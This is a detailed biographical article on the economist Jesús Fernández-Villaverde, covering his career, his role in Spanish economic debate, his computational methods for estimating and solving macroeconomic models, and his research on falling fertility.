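# Jesús Fernández-Villaverde: career, research and public views on AI

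## Education, academic posts and part in Spanish public debate

Jesús Fernández-Villaverde is a Spanish macroeconomist who holds a named chair at the University of Pennsylvania (Penn). Economists know him mainly for his work on dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, which are mathematical models of a whole economy in which households and firms plan ahead while facing random shocks. "General equilibrium" means that all markets must balance at the same time, so a change in wages also affects prices, saving and output. *Jesús Fernández-Villaverde*, from Penn's energy policy institute, the Kleinman Center, calls such models the standard tool of modern quantitative macroeconomics. In recent years he has also used deep learning, which fits neural networks with many layers, to approximate the unknown functions in economic models.

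The wider public knows him for his warnings about falling birth rates. The usual measure is the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if she lived through her childbearing years with a given year's birth rates at each age. The replacement rate is the level that keeps a population constant in the long run without migration, about 2.1 where few people die young. He argued in *Interview with Jesús Fernández-Villaverde*, a podcast by Britain's Society of Professional Economists, that the global fertility rate fell below replacement around 2023.

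### From Madrid to Minnesota and Penn

Fernández-Villaverde grew up in Madrid in the 1980s. He told the economist Jon Hartley on a podcast of the Hoover Institution (2024), a research institute at Stanford University, that he became interested in economics because Spain had high inflation, high unemployment, large deficits and slow growth at the time. His curriculum vitae (CV) of September 2024 (Fernández-Villaverde, 2024) lists degrees in law (1995) and in economics and management (1996) from ICADE, the law and business school of the Comillas Pontifical University in Madrid. He held a La Caixa graduate fellowship from 1996 to 1998.

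Fernández-Villaverde applied to the University of Minnesota because, as an undergraduate, he had come across Thomas Sargent's first macroeconomics textbook, which identified Sargent as a professor there. He did not realise that Sargent had already left. Minnesota was still one of the centres of the approach that builds macroeconomic models from the decisions of forward-looking individuals, the tradition that produced DSGE models. His adviser, according to Hartley, was Lee Ohanian, and the two later wrote together on the Spanish crisis and on growth in China and Italy. He received his doctorate in 2001 with a dissertation on population. He does not present himself as a partisan of the Minnesota school. In the Hoover Institution interview, he said that Minnesota, Chicago and Rochester won the old disputes in macroeconomics on method, while MIT and Harvard won on substance, for instance on whether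 financial frictions and slow-moving prices matter.

The University of Pennsylvania hired him as an assistant professor in 2001. He spent 2005–06 as a visitor at New York University and 2006–07 as an associate professor at Duke University, then returned to Penn at the same rank in 2007. His associate professorship ended in 2011, so he presumably became a full professor that year. He is now the Howard Marks Presidential Professor of Economics. He cannot have held that chair before 2012, when, according to Penn, Howard Marks and his wife Nancy established it. EconPapers' *Details about Jesus Fernandez-Villaverde*, updated in September 2026, still places him at Penn and lists eight of his working papers from that year.

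He directed Penn's graduate programme in economics from 2015 to 2021. He lists 18 doctoral students whose theses he supervised, seven of whom took their first job at a central bank, including five at the Federal Reserve Board in Washington. He also directs the Penn Initiative for the Study of Markets, which he founded because he was dissatisfied with undergraduate teaching. He told Hartley that students learn to solve optimisation problems without understanding the economics behind them, and that they hear little about the history or philosophy of market economies. The initiative was offering six courses that year, and he said that getting support for it had been "a little bit of a struggle".

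### Affiliations and honours

Nearly every profile of him lists two research networks. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) is a private American non-profit that publishes working papers, holds conferences and has a committee that dates US recessions. He was a faculty research fellow there from 2005 to 2007 and has since become a research associate. He also helps run a yearly NBER meeting on methods for dynamic equilibrium models. The Centre for Economic Policy Research (CEPR) is a comparable European network. He calls himself a CEPR research affiliate, while the Civitas Institute's *Jesús Fernández-Villaverde* lists him as a research fellow. Under either title, members keep their university jobs, so the affiliation mainly gives them an outlet for papers and a circle of colleagues.

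Many of his visiting posts have been at central banks. He has been a visiting scholar at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia since 2002 and at the Bank of Spain since 2016, and he held a fellowship at the Bank of England in 2023. An undated OUESS profile on the University of Oxford's website also lists the European Central Bank, which does not appear in his 2024 CV. The profile describes him as a visiting professor at Oxford, where he first taught in 2017. He was a national fellow at Hoover in 2014–15 and is the John H. Makin Visiting Scholar at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank. He is also a non-resident fellow at Civitas, part of the University of Texas at Austin. Hoover and AEI are both on the free-market side of American policy debate, as is the Heritage Foundation, which awarded him its Freedom and Opportunity Academic Prize. His department marked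 the award in *Congratulations to Dr. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde*.

A paper by Fernández-Villaverde and Juan Rubio-Ramírez, his most frequent co-author, won the Richard Stone Prize in applied econometrics for 2004–05. In 2010 he received the Herrero Prize, which goes to an outstanding economist or social scientist in Spain under 40. The Econometric Society, the main international body for mathematical and statistical economics, elected him a fellow in 2020. His latest award is the Barry Prize of the American Academy of Sciences and Letters, which Strain (2026), in *Fernández-Villaverde Awarded the Barry Prize*, announced for AEI in November.

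### Spain after the 2008 crisis

For a few years, his closest institutional tie was to FEDEA (Fundación de Estudios de Economía Aplicada), a private research centre founded in Madrid in 1985. Its patrons include large Spanish companies and banks, and VoxEU wrote in *Welcome Nada Es Gratis our new consortium partner* that it works from "an independent and non-partisan position". Fernández-Villaverde held a research chair there from 2009 to 2013 while he taught at Penn. In those years, Spain's property bubble burst and unemployment passed 20 per cent. He mainly blogged, but he also helped to run a monthly index of the Spanish business cycle and edited books for the foundation.

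The blog Nada es Gratis ("Nothing is free", the Spanish version of "there's no free lunch") went online in June 2009 with four editors: Fernández-Villaverde, Rubio-Ramírez, Antonio Cabrales of the Universidad Carlos III in Madrid and Luis Garicano of the London School of Economics. They wanted to bring research to the general public in a country where, according to VoxEU, economists had taken very little part in policy debates. Fernández-Villaverde wrote 618 entries, by his own count.

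The group set out what it wanted from the government most clearly in *Las reformas estructurales*, a 2010 book that Fernández-Villaverde edited with Garicano and Manuel Bagüés. The government had drafted a Sustainable Economy Law, and the editors asked some of Spain's best-known economists to improve on it. In their introduction, the editors argued that Spain had grown by putting a larger share of its people to work, many of them in construction, and that this source of growth had run out. More than a million homes stood unsold and at least four million people had no job. Yet house prices and wages were barely moving, so the adjustment came entirely through empty houses and lost jobs. The editors called the draft law a very modest step in the right direction.

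Most of the proposals in the volume came from its other contributors. Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez wrote the one on public finance. They proposed a pay-as-you-go rule, under which any law that raised current spending or cut revenue would need an equal saving or tax increase passed at the same time. They also proposed a fiscal council, independent of the government and the parties, that would examine the accounts and publish its assessment. On jobs, the editors backed a proposal from a hundred economists whom FEDEA had coordinated the year before. Spanish employers could choose between permanent contracts, with costly dismissal, and temporary ones, with little protection. The economists wanted a single contract for all workers and wage bargaining closer to the individual firm.

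Some of this later happened, in part. Spain created an independent fiscal authority in 2013, but European rules required one by then, so the economists' influence is hard to judge. FEDEA welcomed important advances in the labour reform of early 2012 but listed what was missing, beginning with hiring contracts, which the government had promised to simplify. Its economists also warned that cheaper dismissal during a deep slump would destroy jobs at first and create them only later. In a general account of its own work, written at about the same time, FEDEA credited its proposals with "a positive influence on Spanish economic policy".

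While he was criticising the government, Fernández-Villaverde was also working for it on MEDEA (Modelo de Equilibrio Dinámico de la Economía Española), a large DSGE model of the Spanish economy for the prime minister's economic office. He describes himself as co-coordinator of its estimation, the step that fits the model to Spanish data, and he published it in 2010 with Rubio-Ramírez and Pablo Burriel. Years later, he explained the use of such a model to Hartley by describing policy advice he had seen at close range. People had presented one simple regression to show that a measure would work, and two years later another whose logic contradicted the first. A DSGE model makes such contradictions harder because every claim has to hold within a single framework. He conceded that a purely statistical model, without theoretical restrictions, will usually fit the data a little better, and he advised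 policymakers to keep several kinds of model at hand.

In 2011 the blog became a book, *Nada es gratis*, which six economists wrote under the joint pseudonym Jorge Juan, after the Madrid street where FEDEA has its office. The publisher's page, Planeta de Libros' *Nada es gratis*, lists them as the four editors of the blog plus Samuel Bentolila and Tano Santos. De la Esperanza (2013), in *Nada es gratis*, a review for ICADE's journal, summarised the book's argument. The public budget had worsened by thirteen percentage points of GDP between 2007 and 2009, about half of it because revenue fell and half because spending rose, chiefly on unemployment benefits and public salaries. The regions made things worse because their income in a given year depended on the tax revenue forecast in the budget, and the correction for what the state actually collected came two years later. A regional government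 in a recession therefore had no immediate reason to cut spending, and had good reason to delay cuts if an election was due in a year.

The chapter on pensions matters most for his later work, because it already rests on demography. The authors compared the population at three dates, the last of them a projection by Spain's statistics institute:

| Year | Working age | Over 65 | Workers-to-be per pensioner |
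|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 18 million | 3 million | 5.6 |
| 2011 | 29 million | 8 million | 3.6 |
| 2049 | 23 million | 18 million | 1.3 |

The last column shows the number of people of working age, employed or not, per person of retirement age. Based on these figures, the authors expected pension spending to rise from 9 per cent of GDP in 2010 to 19 per cent in 2050, and they argued that raising taxes to pay for it would reduce welfare more than trimming pensions would. De la Esperanza recommended the book to all readers. He was a student assistant at Comillas, where Fernández-Villaverde had taken his first degrees, so his praise is weak evidence of how the book was received in Spain as a whole.

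By 2012 Fernández-Villaverde's public commentary had become sharper. He, Garicano and Santos had already warned in a press article, *Recuperar la credibilidad*, that time was running out and that, above all, a government must not deny the crisis. In June 2012 Fernández-Villaverde (2012) wrote in the newspaper *El Mundo* that Spain's growth model since 1959, based on tourism and mid-technology exports, had been exhausted for a decade. Two days later Penn's Population Studies Center listed him among a group of Spanish economists calling for a new government. According to Molina and Steinberg, writing on the website of the Real Instituto Elcano, a Madrid think tank, he, Garicano and Santos also wanted Spain to stay in the euro and accept sacrifices, even harsher terms from its foreign lenders, because they believed that what competitiveness it had came from membership. The opposing camp wanted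 a devalued peseta and a parliament that answered only to its own voters.

The harshest attack on the group also centres on who decides. Carles Sirera, a historian at the University of Valencia, wrote in *How academic blogs sought a technocratic coup in Spain* (2015) that the Nada es Gratis bloggers had flattered the conservative leader Mariano Rajoy before the 2011 election and dismissed that year's 15M street protests as populism. He also wrote that, when the crisis deepened, they tried to persuade Rajoy to accept a foreign bailout and a cabinet of technocrats, and that they censored and bullied readers who objected. Sirera had quarrelled with the bloggers online. He cites no document for the alleged approach to Rajoy, which he attributes to Garicano, and he never mentions Fernández-Villaverde.

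The charge is partly accurate. Fernández-Villaverde joined the call for a new government and was ready to accept tougher conditions from abroad. The part about 15M fits him badly. On 24 May 2011, nine days after the protests began, he took up what he called one of the protesters' core demands in *A New Electoral System for Spain* (Fernández-Villaverde, 2011) and set out to propose a new way of electing parliament. On censorship, the blog's stated policy was to let readers comment on every post within the rules of civil discourse.

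The group also had trouble with FEDEA, its host. Around the start of 2014, Pastor reported in *Spain's media limited freedom of expression is a recipe for disaster* that three of the blog's founders and editors, whom she did not name, had left after disagreements with the managing team and the government. Fernández-Villaverde's chair at FEDEA had ended in 2013, so he may have been one of the three, but the date does not establish this. In its report for 2014, FEDEA called the involvement of its patrons fundamental and described a stronger role for their executive committee. Fernández-Villaverde stayed with the blog as vice-president of the association Nada es Gratis until 2017. In December 2024 he gave a keynote lecture in Madrid on "Spain in Trouble".

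## Computer methods for solving and estimating models of the economy

Anyone who builds a DSGE model faces two computing problems. Solving the model means finding its decision rules, for example how much households save at each level of wealth and productivity. Estimating it means choosing parameter values that fit the data, as Fernández-Villaverde did with MEDEA. He has worked on both problems since his student days, and he lists himself as a principal user of the University of Minnesota's supercomputer institute from 2000 to 2003.

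### The likelihood and the particle filter

The likelihood is the probability that a model with given parameter values assigns to the observed data. An economist who can compute it can search for parameter values that make the data more probable, or compare two rival models. In the early 2000s, nobody could compute it exactly for most DSGE models. Economists either matched the model to a few chosen statistics, such as the volatility of output, or replaced its curved decision rules with straight lines and computed the likelihood of that simpler model.

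Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez (2006), in *Estimating Macroeconomic Models*, offered a way to keep the curves. The *Review of Economic Studies* published the paper in 2007. They start from two equations that cover a large class of models:

$$S_t = f(S_{t-1}, W_t; \gamma)$$

$$Y_t = g(S_t, V_t; \gamma)$$

The first is the state equation. $S_t$ contains the state variables, the quantities one must know today to work out what the model economy does next. $W_t$ contains the shocks that move them, and $\gamma$ contains the parameters. The second is the measurement equation, which links the states to the data $Y_t$. $V_t$ contains disturbances that affect only the data, such as measurement error. In the simplest growth model, the states are capital and productivity, and the data might be output and hours worked.

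Nobody observes the states directly, so working out how probable this quarter's output was requires averaging over every state the economy might have been in, with more weight on those that earlier data made plausible. If $f$ and $g$ are linear and the shocks follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), this average has an exact formula, because a linear function of normal variables is also normal, and means, variances and covariances describe a normal distribution completely. An algorithm called the Kalman filter updates those numbers each quarter and uses them to calculate the likelihood.

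A nonlinear model breaks this shortcut. Once a bell curve has passed through a curved function, it may come out lopsided or with two humps, and no short list of numbers describes it. The average becomes an integral without a formula. The particle filter, which the two economists adapted from statistics, estimates it by simulation:

1. Draw many guesses, or "particles", of the initial state. Call their number $N$.
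2. Draw a random shock for each particle and use the state equation to move it forward one period.
3. Compute how probable the new data would be if that particle were the true state. The average over all particles is the period's contribution to the likelihood, and each particle's share of the total is its weight.
4. Draw $N$ particles from the current set, with replacement, using the weights as probabilities. Good guesses get copied and bad ones tend to disappear.
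5. Return to step 2 with the next period's data, until the sample ends.

Suppose there are only three particles, and they give the new data probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2. The period contributes their average, 0.2, and the weights are one sixth, one half and one third. Multiplying the contributions of all $T$ periods gives the likelihood of the whole sample. In the simplest case, with measurement error in every data series, it is

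$$L(Y^T;\gamma)=\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(Y_t\mid Y^{t-1};\gamma)\approx\prod_{t=1}^{T}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p(Y_t\mid s_t^{i};\gamma)\right]$$

where $Y^{t-1}$ is all the data up to the previous period and $s_t^{i}$ is particle $i$ after step 2. As $N$ grows, the approximation converges on the true value.

The method fails without step 4, because every particle drifts away from the true path of the economy and the one that drifts least ends up with all the weight. In a separate experiment, Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez saw this happen after only 20 periods, while a typical macroeconomic sample has about 200. They also extended the method to models with fewer measurement errors than data series, which are common in macroeconomics. They split the shocks into two groups, simulated one, and solved for the values of the other that make the model reproduce the data exactly.

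Each run of the filter evaluates only one set of parameter values. To estimate a model, the computer has to solve it for a trial set, run all the particles through the whole sample, and then repeat the process with a new set, often thousands of times. The estimated likelihood also jumps as the parameters change, because step 4 either keeps a particle or discards it. The authors therefore reused the same random numbers in every trial and searched with a method that does not need a smooth function. They could not prove that the usual formula for standard errors applied, but reported those errors in the hope that they were approximately right.

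Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez applied their method to the United States after the Second World War, using a model in which the size of the shocks could change over time. The Kalman filter cannot be used to study these changes in volatility, because making the model linear removes them. Other economists had described an abrupt fall in the volatility of the American economy in the mid-1980s. Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez found a gradual decline that began in the late 1950s, stopped in the late 1960s and 1970s, and resumed around 1979. Most of the variation in the volatility of output growth came from shocks to households' preferences rather than to technology.

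*Estimating dynamic equilibrium economies* (Rubio-Ramírez and Fernández-Villaverde, 2005), which won the Richard Stone Prize, compared estimates of the same growth model from the particle filter and the Kalman filter to see how much a linear approximation distorts the results. The particle filter fitted both simulated and real data substantially better, even though the model was nearly linear. The parameter estimates differed little in absolute terms, but the differences had important effects on the model's implied statistics.

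In 2006, the two economists and Manuel Santos published a theoretical companion to this work in *Econometrica*, on what happens when one computes the likelihood from an approximate solution of the model. They proved that, for a sample of fixed size, the approximate likelihood converges to the exact one as the solution improves. They also claimed to have proved that approximation errors small enough for most researchers to ignore have much larger effects on the likelihood, and that these effects grow with the sample size. In *Comments on "Convergence Properties of the Likelihood of Computed Dynamic Models"* (2009), Ackerberg, Geweke and Hahn accepted the first result but showed that the proposition behind the second is false.

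In their counterexample, the true model is $y_t=\gamma+v_t$, where $v_t$ is normal noise, but the economist mistakenly uses $y_t=\gamma+\delta+v_t$. The best estimate of $\gamma$ is then the average of the data minus $\delta$, so the mistake shifts the estimate by exactly $\delta$, however many observations there are. Ackerberg and colleagues then proved, for models without dynamics, that errors in the estimates are of the same order as errors in the solution, and they suspected that the same holds more generally. The introduction to the particle-filter paper repeats the faulty claim, but neither the filter nor the 2005 comparison, which rests on actual estimates, depends on it.

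The filter described here is the basic version. *Estimating DSGE Models*, a later survey by Fernández-Villaverde and Guerrón-Quintana, covers several newer tools, including the tempered particle filter, which brings in the information from each new observation in stages so that fewer particles are wasted.

### Graphics processors and programming languages

Estimating a model requires solving it many times, so the speed of each solution limits which models economists can use. In *Tapping the Supercomputer Under Your Desk* (2010), Aldrich, Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues tried to solve models faster with graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that draw images for computer games. The chip maker NVIDIA had released tools in 2007 that let programmers use GPUs for general calculations. Few economists had tried this when the paper appeared in a journal in 2011.

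The test problem was a small business-cycle model with two state variables, capital $k$ and productivity $z$. Its solution is a value function, which gives the best lifetime welfare the household can expect from each starting point:

$$V(k,z)=\max_{c}\left\{\frac{c^{1-\eta}}{1-\eta}+\beta E\left[V(k',z')\mid z\right]\right\}$$

Here $c$ is consumption, $\eta$ measures aversion to risk, $\beta$ is the weight on the future, $E$ is the expected value and a prime marks next period's values. Whatever the household does not consume becomes part of next period's capital. Because $V$ appears on both sides of the equation, value function iteration starts from any guess of $V$ at a grid of points, computes the right-hand side to get a better guess, and repeats until the values stop changing. Within each round, the calculations at different grid points are independent, so a GPU with 240 small processors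 can do many of them at once.

With 65,536 values of capital and four of productivity, the grid had 262,144 points. Aldrich and colleagues timed an ordinary processor (CPU) and a GPU with two ways of finding the best choice at each point:

| Search method | CPU (seconds) | GPU (seconds) | CPU time / GPU time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | 24,588.50 | 48.32 | 509 |
| Grid search, with a full search only every 20th round | 10,056.00 | 3,470.91 | 2.9 |

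The first row shows a drop in running time from nearly seven hours to less than a minute. A fairer comparison uses the best method for each chip, and there the GPU was 208 times faster. On very coarse grids the GPU was slower, because setting up its memory took more than a second regardless of the size of the problem. Fernández-Villaverde and his coauthors considered their figures a lower bound, since cards with eight times as many processors were already on sale. The second row shows that the gain depends heavily on whether the algorithm splits into independent pieces, which matters for anyone who hopes to speed up an existing program.

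Fernández-Villaverde has continued to explore unusual hardware in his later papers. One is about chips whose circuits the user can reconfigure. Another, written with Isaiah Hull, solves a business-cycle model on a quantum annealer, a specialised kind of quantum computer.

In 2014, most economists chose a programming language largely by habit and hearsay. In *A Comparison of Programming Languages in Economics*, Aruoba and Fernández-Villaverde (2014) wrote the same algorithm in eight languages and timed it on a Mac and a Windows computer. They used value function iteration on a growth model with 17,820 values of capital and five of productivity. They assumed that capital wears out completely each period, which is unrealistic but gives the model an exact formula for its solution, so they could check the computed savings rule. Its largest error was 0.0059 per cent. All the programs took 257 iterations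 and gave identical answers.

They chose the grid so that C++, the fastest language, would finish in about a second. The others took longer by these factors:

| Language | Time relative to C++ |
|---|---|
| Fortran | 1.05–1.07 |
| Java | 2.10–2.69 |
| Julia | 2.64–2.70 |
| Matlab | 9–11 |
| Python, with the PyPy implementation | about 44–48 |
| Python, standard interpreter | 155–269 |
| R, compiled | 243–282 |
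| R, not compiled | 475–491 |

Mathematica took about three times as long as C++, but only after Fernández-Villaverde and his co-author had rewritten the program to suit it. Economists could also get most of the benefit of C++ while still working in their preferred language. When only the central calculation was moved into C++, Matlab took 1.24 to 1.64 times as long as pure C++, and R took 3.66 to 5.41 times as long.

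Aruoba and Fernández-Villaverde deliberately avoided tricks that suit one language, because they wanted to compare the languages rather than their own skill in each. Users of the slower languages could object that an expert would have written better code. In a Julia forum thread also titled *A Comparison of Programming Languages in Economics*, someone writing as one of the authors gave a practical reason for avoiding such tricks. Heavily optimised Julia code might have run in 1.1 seconds instead of 1.6, but it would have looked strange to an economist used to Matlab, who would not have cared about the half second.

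The published version, *A Comparison of Programming Languages in Macroeconomics* (2015), covers the same eight languages. A later test on VoxEU found broadly similar results for computation, with C fastest, Julia close behind and standard Python far slower. R was easily the fastest at loading a data file of almost eight gigabytes, so an economist who mostly handles large data sets would draw a different conclusion from one who solves models.

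### Neural networks in place of grids

Faster chips and languages help only up to a point, because the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables, a problem known as the curse of dimensionality. With ten grid points for each of $d$ state variables, the grid needs $10^d$ points, so six variables need a million points and ten need ten billion. At eight bytes per number, storing a single function on the ten-variable grid takes 80 gigabytes. If the work grows in proportion to the number of points, a machine 500 times faster can handle fewer than three extra variables in the same time.

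Many questions in macroeconomics need far more than that. If households differ in wealth and the differences affect interest rates, then each household's wealth is in principle a state variable. Scheidegger's graduate lecture notes, *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), work through an economy with 56 agents. A grid with ten points for each agent's wealth would have $10^{56}$ points in total.

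A neural network avoids the grid by representing the unknown function with a formula that has many adjustable parameters. The network takes the state variables as inputs and returns, say, consumption. Its size does not have to grow as $10^d$. No one needs to supply it with correct answers, because the model's own equations provide the test. In the business-cycle model above, a household that plans well must satisfy

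$$c^{-\eta}=\beta E\left[(c')^{-\eta}\left(\alpha z'(k')^{\alpha-1}+1-\delta\right)\right]$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of capital in income and $\delta$ the rate at which capital wears out. The left side is what one more unit of consumption is worth today. The right side is what it would be worth if the household saved it, earned the return and consumed the proceeds tomorrow. The computer plugs the network's consumption rule into both sides at a sample of states, squares the gaps and averages them. It then adjusts the parameters to shrink that average. The sample usually comes from simulating the economy with the current version of the rule, so the effort goes to states that the economy actually visits.

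In "Financial Frictions and the Wealth Distribution" (*Econometrica*, 2023), Fernández-Villaverde, Galo Nuño and Samuel Hurtado use a neural network only for households' forecasts. Households in the model have uncertain incomes and lend to a financial sector that owns the capital. To decide how much to save, they have to forecast total debt and the financial sector's net worth. Earlier work typically assumed a linear forecasting rule, but here the network learns a nonlinear one from simulated data. Fernández-Villaverde and his coauthors found that, when no new shocks arrive, the economy can settle at more than one level of debt relative to net worth. It also recovers more slowly from a bad shock when the financial sector is more indebted. A linear forecasting rule could easily have missed both effects.

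Fernández-Villaverde and three co-authors, including Mahdi Ebrahimi Kahou and Jesse Perla, addressed the large number of state variables directly in "Exploiting Symmetry in High-Dimensional Dynamic Programming". Their example is an industry with many firms, each with its own capital stock. If the firms are alike apart from their capital, swapping the labels of any two makes no difference to the result. They therefore build a network whose output stays the same under any such swap, so it has far less to learn. With many firms, the individual shocks also nearly cancel out, so one random draw of those shocks can replace an average over many possible draws. They checked the method on a version of the model with a known solution before applying it to versions without one.

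By 2026 universities were teaching such methods to doctoral students. Scheidegger also covers Gaussian processes, an alternative to neural networks for getting around the curse of dimensionality. This statistical technique fits a smooth function and estimates the uncertainty of the fit at each point. Researchers have combined it with methods that find the few directions in which a function varies most to solve models with up to 500 state variables.

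The economists who develop these solvers have also raised serious doubts about their accuracy. A network trained on simulated states can satisfy the model's equations almost perfectly in those states and still be badly wrong about events the simulation rarely produced, such as a financial crash or a disaster, which are often what an economist wants to study. Schaab and Scheidegger (2026) demonstrated the problem in *Equilibrium World Models*, using a model of several countries with rare disasters. The standard neural solver failed to reach a verified solution from any of its random starting points, and its errors were about ten times as large in disaster states as on its usual path.

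To fix this, they train the network on a wider set of states, including disasters and hypothetical situations, and test it on states it has not seen. That version converged from nearly every starting point. They were promoting their own method, however, and chose a model that is hard for its rival. They also accept that a well-tuned standard solver is accurate on the path it simulates. Still, their result means that a low average error, which such papers usually report, is weak support for conclusions about a crisis unless the test included crisis states.

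Another doubt is that the equations may have several solutions. In many models, paths on which households pile up capital forever, for no benefit, also satisfy the equation that compares consumption today and tomorrow. Economists rule these paths out with a separate condition on the distant future, which is hard to impose on a computer. "Spooky Boundaries at a Distance", a working paper by Fernández-Villaverde, Kahou, Perla and two other co-authors, addresses this problem. Training tends to favour flat, smooth functions over explosive ones, so the network usually reaches the economically sensible solution without anyone imposing that condition. The paper shows this in standard growth models, but it isn't guaranteed for every model.

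These methods don't help if the model describes the economy poorly. In the particle-filter paper, Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez called macroeconomic models "false by construction" and gave this as a reason to use the likelihood, which still behaves well when every candidate model is wrong and lets economists judge which one is closest to the data. They added that simpler methods are sometimes preferable, for instance when a model is only partly specified.

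 They added that simpler methods are sometimes preferable, for instance when a model is only partly specified.

A better fit cannot show whether people form expectations as these models assume. Under rational expectations, a household in an economy with unequal wealth has to forecast how the entire distribution of wealth will change. Schaab and Scheidegger acknowledge that this requirement has made the assumption contentious, and cite a 2026 critique by the economist Benjamin Moll. Their method keeps the assumption but reduces the computation it requires. "Financial Frictions and the Wealth Distribution" relaxes the assumption somewhat, since its households forecast from a few totals and ignore the rest of the distribution.

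## Population research from the 2001 dissertation to the 2026 paper

Population was Fernández-Villaverde's first research subject, and after two decades spent mainly on computation and macroeconomic models he has come back to it.

### Malthus and English families

In 1798, Thomas Malthus argued that higher incomes make a population grow and that the extra people then push incomes back down. England roughly followed this pattern until the Industrial Revolution. After that, income per head kept rising while families became smaller. In *Was Malthus Right?*, Fernández-Villaverde (2001) traced the change to machinery becoming cheaper relative to other goods. Firms bought more machines, and the pay of the skilled workers who ran them rose. Parents then gained more from schooling a few children than from raising many.

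He built a model in which families choose how many children to have and how long to educate them, and he set its parameters to match English data. In the model, the falling price of machinery accounted for more than 60 per cent of the decline in fertility during England's transition and over half of the growth in income per head. Neither lower mortality nor technical progress that raised all productivity equally could explain the decline. On this account, Malthus was right about the centuries before the Industrial Revolution, and Ponce (2023) reads the paper the same way. The paper dates from November 2001, the year of his doctorate, and has the same subject as his dissertation, so it is probably part of the dissertation or a revision of it.

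In May 2026, Fernández-Villaverde told the journalist Derek Thompson, in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*, that his 2001 dissertation had already led him to expect a large drop in fertility. Colombian women were having nearly three children each in 2001, and he said he would have guessed then that the figure would fall to 1.7 or 1.8 by 2026. It is actually about 1.1. He reconstructed that guess 25 years later, so it can't be checked, though even as he tells it, he underestimated the decline. His theory explained why families go from seven children to two, but he says he has no good explanation for why they then go from two to one.

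### Birth rates in 186 countries

The 2001 model covered one country. Delventhal, Fernández-Villaverde and Guner (2024), in *Demographic Transitions Across Time and Space*, collected yearly births and deaths per 1,000 people for 186 countries, with about 16,200 observations of each, the earliest from 1541. The total fertility rate would have measured behaviour better, but it requires birth rates by mother's age, which many countries still measure badly.

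For each country, they assumed that the birth rate $y_t$ is flat at first, falls in a straight line and then becomes flat again:

$$y_t=\begin{cases}\alpha_1+\varepsilon_t & t\le\tau_2\\[4pt] \dfrac{\tau_3-t}{\tau_3-\tau_2}\,\alpha_1+\dfrac{t-\tau_2}{\tau_3-\tau_2}\,\alpha_3+\varepsilon_t & \tau_2<t<\tau_3\\[4pt] \alpha_3+\varepsilon_t & t\ge\tau_3\end{cases}$$

Here $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_3$ are the levels before and after the fall, $\tau_2$ and $\tau_3$ are the dates when it starts and ends, and $\varepsilon_t$ is noise. For any pair of dates, ordinary least squares gives the two levels. A computer then searches for the pair of dates that fits best. The same method gives the levels and dates for death rates.

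In Great Britain, the birth rate fell from 1885 to 1937, and in Spain from 1890 to 1999. By 2016, 175 of the 186 countries studied had completed the fall in death rates, but only 80 had completed the fall in birth rates. Chad was the only country without a detectable start to this fall in births. Later transitions were faster. A drop of 20 births per 1,000 people took more than a century in countries that started in the 1800s, and about 50 years in those that started in the 1900s.

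Births were more likely to start falling in a country if they had already done so in others close to it in both distance and language. Fernández-Villaverde and Guner (2026) repeated this test with newer data in *Demographic Transitions*. A model that used only income to predict when births would start to fall had a fit of 0.08, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Adding earlier transitions elsewhere, especially in close neighbours, raised the fit to 0.40. Fernández-Villaverde and Guner call this "demographic contagion", although neighbours may also start at similar times because they share a religion, a trading partner or a colonial history. The 2024 version reported that countries had started at a similar income per head throughout history, about $2,700 on average, but in the new data, those that started after 1990 did so at about half that level.

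To explain these patterns, Delventhal and his co-authors extended the logic of the 2001 paper to the whole world. In their model, new technology appears in Great Britain and spreads outwards, raising the reward for education wherever it arrives, and parents respond by having fewer children. The model uses only one fact about each other country, its distance from Britain. It reproduces the histories of Denmark and Spain well and those of Chile and Malaysia fairly well, but fails for Chad. When they removed the rising reward for skill, Britain's simulated birth rate fell only to about 25 per 1,000 instead of 12.

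The flat final stage has aged badly. It was an assumption, and in calibrating the model for Britain the authors also assumed that births and deaths would balance after 2070. Instead, fertility has kept falling in most of the countries that were already at or below replacement. Fernández-Villaverde and Guner report these total fertility rates, among others:

| Country | 2010 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
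| South Korea | 1.23 | 0.72 |
| China | 1.69 | 1.00 |
| Chile | 1.84 | 1.17 |
| Finland | 1.86 | 1.28 |
| France | 2.02 | 1.64 |

### "Terra Incognita"

Fernández-Villaverde took up this second decline in "Terra Incognita: The Economics of a Shrinking World", a paper of August 2026 with Patrick Norrick of Northwestern University. They fitted a single-factor model to fertility in 236 countries and territories since 1950. Such a model has the general form

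$$\text{TFR}_{i,t}=\lambda_i F_t+u_{i,t}$$

where $F_t$ is a component common to the whole world, $\lambda_i$ is country $i$'s sensitivity to it and $u_{i,t}$ is whatever is particular to that country. According to the abstract, which Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* reprints, the common component peaked in 1978. What pushes fertility down today is the countries' own trends, of which 219 are negative and none is levelling off. The fall has come mainly in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer, less educated women.

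Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick then consider the common explanations for the decline, in passages that Sawyer copied to a mailing list (*New Paper*, 2026). They think smartphones speed up the decline more than they cause it. Expensive housing makes renters poorer but owners richer, so it could either add to the decline or reduce it. That leaves changing preferences and social norms, which they accept "more by elimination than by conviction".

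Their own conjecture is that modernity itself lowers fertility, because a society of large organisations and formal credentials makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none. Women's roles outside the home have also changed faster than men's roles inside it. They argue that because children come in whole numbers, a very small change in conditions can move a generation from 1.8 children per woman to 1.3. That drop still means 50 fewer births for every 100 women, so the argument only works if many women are close to undecided about having one more child.

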